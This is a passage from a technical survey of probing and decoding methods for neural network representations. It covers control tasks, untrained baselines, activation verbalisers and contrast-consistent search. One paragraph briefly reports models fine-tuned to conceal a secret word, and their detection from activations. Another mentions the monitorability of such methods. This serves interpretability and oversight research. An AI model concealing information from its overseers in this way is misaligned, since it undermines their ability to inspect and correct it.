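The control task can detect a probe that succeeds by memorising a label for each word, but not one that succeeds by computing the answer itself. For example, one decoder from the previous section recovers the input text and passes it to a program that computes truth tables. It gets every real truth table right but does badly on random ones, because the program computes logic and cannot store arbitrary answers. Its selectivity is therefore very high, even though all of the logic is in the decoder.

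This is a serious objection if selectivity is the only safeguard. It matters less for the probes that Hewitt and Liang tested, since a linear map cannot implement a parser. Hewitt and Liang also present control tasks as a complement to comparisons with untrained networks. Such a comparison would reveal the problem with the decoder in this example, because the decoder would do just as well on any network that preserves the text, trained or not.

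Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because it can result from a well-organised representation. Suppose a network computes the truth function of every formula in p and q, and gives two formulas the same vector exactly when they are logically equivalent. A control task could then assign a random table to each of the 16 truth functions. If the 16 vectors are linearly independent, a linear decoder can easily learn the random tables and apply them to new formulas, so selectivity is zero.

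Zero selectivity is still the right result if the question is only whether the decoder's success is evidence that the vectors are arranged according to "and" and "not". It is not, because the decoder could have matched these vectors to any 16 tables. A different control, which gives each formula its own random table, would help test whether the network recognises equivalence. No decoder could fit those tables, because equivalent formulas share a vector and one vector cannot yield two tables. Which explanation a control can rule out depends on whether it randomises over words, formulas or truth functions.

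There is also no principled threshold for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang don't set one, and it is hard to see how they could, because selectivity varies with the amount of training text, the size of the vocabulary and the number of labels. The tagging control has 45 possible labels per word and the edge control has three rules, so selectivities of 6.6 on edges and 4.5 on tags are not on the same scale. Selectivity can still support a comparison with everything else held fixed, such as between an MLP with 10 hidden units and one with 1,000 on the same task and layer. Description length, a later alternative, measures real and random labels on a common scale, in bits, but it doesn't provide a threshold either.

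### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question that control tasks were meant to answer. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. For Pimentel and colleagues this is a false dichotomy. Let $T$ be the real label, $R$ the representation, and $L_T$ the probe's cross-entropy loss, which measures how surprised the probe is on average by the correct labels. Then

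$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - L_T.$$

The right side is the probe's estimate of the information that $R$ carries about $T$. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can be too low but never too high, so Pimentel and colleagues favor the most expressive probe available.

They still want a baseline, and they get one by changing the representation where Hewitt and Liang change the labels. A *control function* $c$ removes something from the representation. Theirs replaces a BERT vector with a context-free one for the same word, such as its fastText vector. The *gain* is the information that this step destroys:

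$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

They estimate the gain by training one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$, then subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's. This estimate can be negative even though the true gain cannot, and for part-of-speech tags it was negative in the six languages where the fastText probe beat the BERT probe. They also tested dependency labelling, in which the probe names the grammatical relation between two linked words. BERT did better than the fastText control in all eleven languages on this task, but by their estimates it held at most 12% more information.

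Like the gap between the two perfect probes discussed earlier, a gain measures what the sentence adds to the word, not how much the probe could have memorised. So the two kinds of control look like answers to different questions, but Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that they are equivalent. They start by rewriting the loss:

$$L_T = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

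The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for an ideal probe. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. They think this justifies Hewitt and Liang's original question, provided that its "or" allows both explanations to be true at once.

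Next they write the same equation for the control label $C$ and subtract:

$$L_C - L_T = I(T;R) - I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T + \text{const}.$$

If $C$ is independent of $R$, then $I(C;R)$ is zero, which leaves the information the researcher wants plus an error of $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$. The estimated gain has an error of the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that it makes no real difference whether one randomises the labels or the representation.

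The independence assumption does not hold for the control task as Hewitt and Liang defined it. Their random tag depends on the word, and the vector reveals the word. If the labels really were independent of the vectors, no probe could predict them on held-out text better than chance, and the linear probe got 71.2%. Suppose instead that $R$ always identifies the word. Then $I(C;R) = H(C)$, and the equation reduces to

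$$L_C - L_T = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T \mid R).$$

For an injective encoding, the last term is the uncertainty that remains about the tag once the whole sentence is known, and it is the same for every network. Only $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$ can vary between networks or probes. This difference is how much further the probe falls short on the random labels than on the real ones. Measured this way, selectivity compares how easy the two sets of labels are to learn from the same vectors, which is arguably what its inventors wanted, and does not estimate the amount of information.

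The experiments do not support the claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz trained tagging probes on multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because it is close to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion. But those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, so a fairer reading is that even switching from accuracy to loss almost completely reorders the probes. Both criteria do support some rough advice, for instance that smaller probes are usually better and that a little weight decay helps.

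### Position along a chain of reasoning

Some studies from 2026 use random labels to control for shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to control for position. They ran a language model twice on each question, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to answer immediately. They then replaced the last vector of the direct prompt with the vector at one token of the reasoning. They labelled the reasoning vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone. Over 25 tasks, the probe's average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

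Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe might therefore just read off how far along the chain a vector lies and predict the success rate for that position. Two controls test this:

- The *origin control* gives all vectors at the same position one random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions, as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognise words. The control probes reached 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197.
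- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. Every position keeps its success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random. The control probes reached 0.552 and 0.532, and that is all that knowing the success rates is worth. Selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263 on average, and it was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

The second control addresses the worry more directly because it keeps the pattern that a probe might exploit. Together, the two controls make it very unlikely that position explains the average result. The result was weakest for Qwen on a task about causal judgements, where the probe scored 0.524, barely above chance, and its selectivity against the origin control was slightly negative.

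Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Each question supplies one vector per position, so recovering and failed vectors at the same position always come from different questions. A probe that detects easy questions could therefore pass both. Shuffling the labels along the chain within each question would test for this, because it would preserve each question's success rate.

### Surface differences between test sets

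In the preprint *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) asks whether a probe can detect if a model was trained on a benchmark. The probe is trained to separate the model's activations on the benchmark's items from its activations on a reference set that was not in its training data. But two sets of text nearly always differ in topic, style or length, and the probe will use any difference that helps separate them.

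One control replaces each item's label with a separate coin toss. Since no item occurs twice, memorising the training labels cannot help on held-out items, and a score above chance points to a leak, for example in how the code splits the data. This control can catch a faulty pipeline, but it does not measure how flexible the probe is.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, draw too strong a conclusion from a control of this kind. They trained a linear probe on the activations of a vision-language model to predict the right answer, A to D, to 191 questions about images. For the control they gave each question a random letter, and they take the resulting selectivity to show that the probe's capacity does not explain its accuracy. The control cannot show this, because even a lookup table would score only about 25% on the random letters of held-out questions. In addition, A is the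 right answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so answering A every time scores 37%, and part of the measured selectivity may come from this imbalance. Hewitt and Liang avoided this second problem by drawing their random tags from the real frequencies.

To deal with surface differences, Braun adds a second control, a classifier that sees only features that cannot depend on whether the model under test remembers the items. These include character sequences, item length, an average of the token embeddings, and how predictable the text is to a different model. The obvious next step is to subtract this classifier's accuracy from the probe's and treat the difference as evidence that the model remembers the items.

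That subtraction is unreliable. Braun simulated 96-dimensional activations for two sets that differed only on the surface, so any finding of contamination was a false alarm. The test raised a false alarm in 3% of runs when the control classifier had 96 surface features, 53% when it had 400, and 98.8% when it had 1,200. Adding features made the control classifier harder to fit on the same number of items, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% and the probe's lead over it grew. Selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense avoids this problem because both accuracies in the subtraction come from the same kind of probe applied to the same vectors.

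Braun's alternative compares the probe's accuracy between layers, so that the control classifier cancels out. In simulations, this kept false alarms at 2.5% or less when surface differences were equally visible at every layer. In real models their visibility differs between layers, and on one pair of test sets from different periods the baseline accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points. Correcting for this variation requires an estimate from the reference set, and that estimate was noisier than the quantity it was meant to correct. The p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for that noise, and Braun reports no contamination in any of the models tested.

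### Training without correct answers

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that Hewitt and Liang's worry still applies to most probes of language models, because researchers still train the probes on correct answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues instead train the whole model by reinforcement learning and use a coin toss to decide which of its responses earn a reward. These rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on what the model already has and what the prompt supplies.

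In one experiment they trained a checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2 in this way 16 times and tested it on arithmetic problems. The best run raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. An earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses with the same rewards, never got above 9.5%. The comparison between checkpoints is informative, but the 80% should be interpreted with some care, because picking out the best run requires the correct answers again. The method also changes the network's weights, so it measures what further training could bring out of a model, whereas a probe reads the representations the model has now.

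## Comparisons with untrained networks and with the input alone

A control task keeps the network and changes the labels. Some researchers instead keep the labels and replace the trained network with one that has the same architecture but random initial weights. Others give the decoder the network's input directly. If the decoder does equally well in either case, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training created the structure it decodes.

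A test on a frozen network still needs a comparison with an untrained network. In *Probing the Latent World*, a small quantizer sorts the vectors of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight symbols, and some symbols turn up more often for one kind of action than for another. The paper attributes this structure "entirely" to V-JEPA 2's pre-trained representations because the model's weights never change during the test. Freezing the weights stops the model from adapting to the probe. But a network with random weights can be frozen too, and its symbols might well also differ between actions, because videos of different actions already differ in their pixels. The paper's baseline is Gaussian noise, which cannot rule this out because it has no connection to the videos.

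### Random encoders that tag words

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones. Their decoder, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted each word's part of speech (45 options) and "supertag" (1,327 options). A supertag specifies how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag of "the" specifies that it combines with a noun to its right to form a noun phrase.

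The table gives the decoder's accuracy, in percent, after training on all of the tagged sentences, 10% of them, or 1%. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The network scores are for the best layer above the word embeddings. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing a word's most frequent tag.

| Tags | Decoder's training data | Trained | Untrained | Gap | Most frequent tag |
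|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 3.1 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 5.5 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 20.3 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 7.7 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 13.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 21.9 | 62.3 |

When the decoder is trained on all the labeled data, a network trained on 63 million sentences improves part-of-speech tagging by only about three points over an untrained network. When the decoder is trained on 1% of the labeled data, accuracy with the trained network drops by only about two points, while accuracy with the untrained network falls below that of guessing the tag from the word alone.

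The amount of tagged data can even change which network does better. Zhang and Bowman also tested autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input sentence. The untrained network beat every autoencoder on both kinds of tag when all the tagged data was used, but every autoencoder beat it when only 1% was used.

Their explanation is that an untrained network's vector for a word still reveals the neighbouring words, and a decoder with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained decoders to identify which of about 1,000 fairly common words appeared a few positions away. The untrained networks did better than all the trained ones.

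They conclude from this that the trained networks' tagging accuracy does not come simply from memorised words. The experiment supports this conclusion only for the trained networks' advantage over the untrained ones, since the trained networks tag better even though neighbouring words are harder to identify from their representations. It doesn't show how much of the 96.9% accuracy comes from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang used random tags to show how much an MLP can memorise.

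Untrained networks are also a useful check on comparisons between layers. In most of the trained networks, the first layer was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. The untrained networks showed the same pattern, at about 94% for the first layer and 90% for the second, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the architecture rather than training.

### What a tie leaves open

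We should expect a powerful decoder to do well on an untrained network. Random weights rarely give different inputs the same representation, so an unrestricted decoder can pass the test regardless of what training would have added. Sutter and colleagues similarly found, using interventions, that a flexible enough map could align untrained Pythia language models with an algorithm.

Training can make labels learnable from fewer examples even when a decoder scores the same on the trained and untrained networks. Suppose training gives each of the 16 truth functions a vector whose first four entries are its truth table, while the untrained network gives each a random vector. A linear decoder fitted to all 16 functions scores 100% on both networks. If we fit it to only eight well-chosen functions, it can still get the other eight right on the trained network, but on the untrained one it gets only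 about half of their truth-table entries right. A test that fits the decoder to every function can't detect this difference. Description length measures it by counting the bits needed to learn the labels.

A lead over the untrained network shows that training made the labels easier to predict, but not why. Training might help a tagger by grouping words with similar meanings, for instance, even if the network doesn't represent the grammatical structure that the researcher has in mind.

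### Colour circles before training

An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) studied how changes of colour affect the features of vision networks. Sun rendered shapes, rotated their hue through the full colour circle, and recorded the features at each step. The features trace a closed loop, which can be split into harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once per turn of the hue, the second goes round twice, and so on. In pre-trained networks, the first two harmonics accounted for 84–88% of the loop's energy (its variation around the average) and rotated in nearly the same planes for every shape.

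This colour wheel does not appear to depend on training, since an untrained network scored 0.976 under the same protocol and a trained one scored 0.868. Sun describes the score as how purely the network preserves the loop's "algebraic shape", or roughly how well the features keep the regular, circular pattern of the hue changes.

The pattern is already in the images. Raw pixels scored 0.9997 on a related measure of whether the loops for different shapes are in step, while a trained network scored 0.971 in an early layer and 0.906 in a late one. Sun concludes that the structure comes largely from the input and the architecture, and that training selects and reorganises it. The comparison used only one random seed per condition, so the size of the gap between 0.976 and 0.868 is uncertain, but one untrained network with a high score is enough to show that the pattern does not require training.

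The untrained network's higher score does not mean that it represents colour better. A network that copied its input unchanged would presumably score even higher. Training a network to recognise objects can lead it to discard some information about hue, which may partly explain the trained network's lower score.

### Language models as decoders

The most expressive decoders now in use are large language models. In *activation verbalisation*, researchers insert activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbaliser, which describes them or answers questions about them in English. The verbaliser has its own grammar, reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a correct answer may depend very little on the target's activations.

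In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions convey anything beyond the input text. They call information "privileged" if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They examined two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into a language model without further training. LIT inserts a whole layer's vectors, one for each token, into a model fine-tuned to answer questions about them.

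The paper's first experiment used six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, the same language model received the question and the original text but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on two questions about athletes, so the paper's claim that neither method beats the baseline holds only for the averages. Still, this test can hardly show that a verbaliser uses any information beyond the text, because the baseline does so well with the text alone.

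LIT never sees the text, so it has to get its information from the activations, which it could do by reconstructing the text and then answering as any language model would. To test whether this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to recover text from activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the recovered text and the question. When the inversion model received a whole layer, this two-step procedure also averaged 0.64. With only one vector, it averaged about 0.3 using the better of their two inversion models. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when restricted to the same layer and a single attempt.

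This procedure implements the decoder from the inversion proof, which recovers the input and then labels it. It shows that these two steps are enough to reach LIT's scores, though it doesn't prove that LIT works this way internally.

### Facts that only one model has learned

A better test needs questions that cannot be answered from the input text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then asked verbalisers about those people. The prompts mentioned the people but not the facts about them, so a verbaliser could get those facts only from the activations.

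This test, called PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit the apparent origin of the name. The shuffled version breaks this link, and in the fantasy version both the names and the attributes are made up. When asked for a person's country, LIT scored 0.72 on the original version, 0.03 on the shuffled one and 0.00 on the fantasy one. A language model given no activations scored 0.36, 0.02 and 0.00. On the fantasy version, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero for all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts. Much of the success on the original version therefore seems to come from stereotypes about names.

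A further experiment reversed the roles, so that the verbaliser had learned about the fantasy people and the target had not. A faithful description of the target's activations should therefore have scored zero, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. The averages were 0.27 for LIT and 0.37 for Patchscopes, slightly higher than the 0.24 and 0.35 in another experiment where both models had learned the fantasy facts. The comparison is rough because the two test sets may differ, but using a target that had learned the facts apparently did not improve the verbalisers' scores.

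The zeros are harder to interpret, because even a logistic probe trained on the target's activations scored only between 0.18 and 0.38 on an easier fantasy set with at most ten options per attribute. The facts may have been hard for any decoder to extract from these activations, so the zeros may not be due entirely to the verbalisers.

### Newer verbalisers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) respond to this worry in *Activation Oracles*. They trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples and tested them mainly on information missing from the input. One test used target models that Cywiński and colleagues, in an earlier study, had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also built a shuffled version of PersonaQA, because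 the original was not public. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbaliser to about 14% with the fully trained one. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. These scores are low, but they are evidence of some privileged information, because the prompt contained only the person's name and the verbaliser had never been trained on the biographies.

Subtraction is another way to remove the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbaliser that reads the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. The paper also checks for false positives by counting how often a target word appears in descriptions of models trained on other words. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions, so its appearance in the description of a model trained on "book" is weak evidence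 that the verbaliser detected it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbaliser without any correct answers. A second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the verbaliser's description, and the description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate (Anthropic, *natural language autoencoders*). But repeating the input text could also score well, since the text produced the activation. Both models also begin their training on summaries of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

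An accurate reconstruction may therefore show only that the description identifies the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's independent version of the method, in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, explicitly aim to recover the source text. Their method, AVPO, reconstructs it from one activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. With Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier verbaliser. Their main comparison is with other verbalisers. Because the score measures how much of the text survives, the original text would be more of a ceiling than a baseline, and we would learn nothing about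 the model from a perfect score except its input.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) include a text baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model read either the text itself or descriptions of 4 to 8 of its own activations on that text. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read only the text.

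Both results are possible because Qwen3-8B computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the author than the text does. The descriptions make some of that information easier for Qwen3-8B to report, and a stronger reader can find it without them. This advantage may not extend to other questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

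The comparison with Qwen3-8B also does not show how much of the gain comes from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of Qwen3-8B but received a lot of extra training, while the model that read the text received none. Giving comparable training to a copy that reads the text would help separate the effect of the training from that of the activations.

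## Experiments that plant a rival feature or change the meaning of symbols

A decoder can do better than a random-label control and an untrained network and still read a different feature from the one its designer intended. Some researchers test for this by adding a known distraction to the inputs and checking whether the decoder picks it up. Others give the symbols new meanings, or replace the words with nonsense, and measure how much accuracy falls.

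### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out what a language model knows without telling a probe which statements are true. CCS uses the negation clause of the logical criterion as a training objective.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", $x_i^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x_i^-$ is the question followed by "No". The language model produces a vector for each. The two vectors differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the ending, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then maps each normalised vector $\tilde\phi(x)$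 to a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input. The second term, the confidence loss, rules that out because it is zero only when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Without the first term, a probe could output 0 for every input. After training, the probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ is above 0.5.

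The loss does not determine which answer means "true", since a confident probe that reverses all its answers does equally well. Burns and colleagues used the labels only to make this choice, and reported whichever orientation was more accurate. The choice can be made without labels by joining statements with "and". If one statement is true and another is false, their conjunction is false, but a reversed probe would call it true. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

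Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training data had included nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%.

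"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests its probe, CCS, by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that the models behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual text. The result therefore may not show that the probe finds what the model knows even when the model's answers are wrong.

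### Every yes-or-no feature has a probe with zero loss

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss cannot tell truth from any other binary feature of the questions. Let $h$ assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all, such as by whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

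$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The probe's consistency loss is $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is $\min\{h(q_i), 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. The total cannot be lower, and the probe answers each question with exactly $h(q_i)$. For $N$ questions there are $2^N$ such probes, one for each way of answering them.

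The loss allows this because it only ever compares the two answers to the same question. Reversing the answer to one question has no effect on the loss for the others. A second theorem extends the result to probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any set of answers, and wherever the probe disagrees with those answers, replace both of its probabilities with one minus their value. The probe now gives the chosen answers and has the same loss as before. (This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which in its original form favours probabilities near 0 over probabilities near 1.)

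Like the inversion proof, these theorems show that a decoder exists. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express it and that training may not find it. But for small datasets, a linear probe can express nearly all of these features. Normalisation makes the "Yes" vectors sum to zero, and likewise the "No" vectors. If the $2N$ vectors are otherwise linearly independent, which takes at least $2N - 2$ dimensions, a linear probe can bring the loss as close to zero as we like for every $h$ except the two that give all questions the same answer. A layer with 4,096 entries is large enough for 2,049 questions.

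Testing on held-out questions would expose a probe for an arbitrary $h$, but not one that has learned some other real feature of the text that is also present in the new questions.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues planted such features to see whether CCS would find them. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B and two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5, the original and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their datasets were IMDb film reviews, BoolQ questions about a passage, and DBpedia texts to sort by topic. In each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. They also tried two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering.

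In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a sentence that called it positive or negative. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. With the ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods classified Chinchilla's activations by sentiment with high accuracy. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

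Both statements in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and violate consistency. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that a probe can still pick up the added word because the model may also represent combinations of features. One such combination is saying "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Exactly one statement in each pair has this property, so it differs between the two statements just as truth does, and a probe that detects it will sort the questions by their added word.

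The unsupervised methods did not always find the planted words. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still found Chinchilla's topic labels, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. The planted words had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5. With the original T5 on DBpedia, every unsupervised method stayed near chance although logistic regression could solve the task, so the information was linearly readable but not prominent enough for these methods to find.

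In a second experiment with a more natural distraction, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. For the instruction-tuned T5, Farquhar and colleagues had to state her opinion several times to get a similarly clear effect. They don't claim that the probes detect a representation of Alice's beliefs, since a probe could get the same score depending only on whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the one attributed to her.

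In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text. The prompt showed her answering example questions correctly, except for questions about companies, which she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, but they did relatively well on other topics. This is the most worrying of the three results, because the prompt was the same for every text and the distraction was no longer a specific word that a probe could match. It is also the least certain, because Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and two other models and found that CCS stayed accurate. They suggest that their models may have been too small to represent Alice's bias clearly.

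Random labels could not have revealed any of this, because CCS trains without labels. Even for an ordinary probe, a planted feature shows which of several available features the training selects, which selectivity does not show. But a method that ignores "Banana" may still pick up another feature that the experimenters did not plant.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more logical conditions would solve the problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict text from the internet. Any coherent set of beliefs respects negation, "and" and entailment, even if it is false, so these conditions cannot single out the model's own knowledge. Similarly, in the example of the 16 vectors, a decoder that swapped p and q satisfied every equation.

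### Why principal component analysis gives similar answers

Burns and colleagues had already tried a simpler method based on the same pairs. For each question, it takes the difference between the two normalised vectors, $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. It then uses PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most and splits the questions at zero along that direction. Although it has no consistency loss, the method averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

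Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers question by question and found that, in every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. They take this as a sign that the consistency loss has little effect. The similar accuracies of CCS and PCA are better evidence, because two unrelated methods can exceed the agreement expected from independence just by both getting the easy questions right.

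Laurito and colleagues explain why the two methods tend to agree. Choose a direction and let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two vectors along it. Both average zero after normalisation, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY).$$

The first two terms are large when the vectors lie far from zero, which makes a probe's answers confident. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the answers consistent. Directions with high variance therefore tend to have low CCS loss, and both methods favour whatever feature is most prominent.

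PCA partly accounts for negation, because swapping the two statements in a pair reverses the sign of their difference and therefore reverses the method's answer. Using pairs already enforces most of the constraint that the consistency loss imposes.

### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by removing prominent distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two vectors in each pair and sorted the averages into clusters. Every pair has one true and one false statement, so truth should mostly cancel out of the average, while an added word such as "Banana" does not. They then normalised the "positive" and "negative" vectors separately within each cluster. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, every "positive" vector in it shares the same combination of "positive" with "Banana", and subtracting their average removes it.

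The table gives their results for Mistral-7B on film reviews, as the fraction of reviews for which the probe found the correct sentiment.

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

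The repair clearly helps with random words, and results from five other models were broadly similar. With Alice's opinion, it raised the accuracy of CCS but made almost no difference to PCA, and on one model, Phi-2, it made the probes worse. Even before the repair, the distraction was weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, most of the original CCS probes performed at chance with Alice's opinion, and only a few learned to predict her opinion.

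Cluster normalisation does not stop the prompt from affecting the result. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B in three ways whether general claims were true. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain question, 0.73 with an instruction to interpret the claim literally, and 0.76 with the same instruction attributed to a Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76. The method relies on distractions showing up in the average of each pair. Someone else's beliefs may not show up there, because they make one statement in each pair "true" and the other "false", so they cancel out just as truth does. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

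### Giving program instructions new meanings

The compositional criterion raises a different worry, that a network's states might hold only a list of the symbols it has processed and a probe might learn the rules for combining them. Random labels cannot expose such a probe, just as they could not expose the decoder that computed truth tables. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) therefore replaces the real meanings with other meanings that combine by the same rules.

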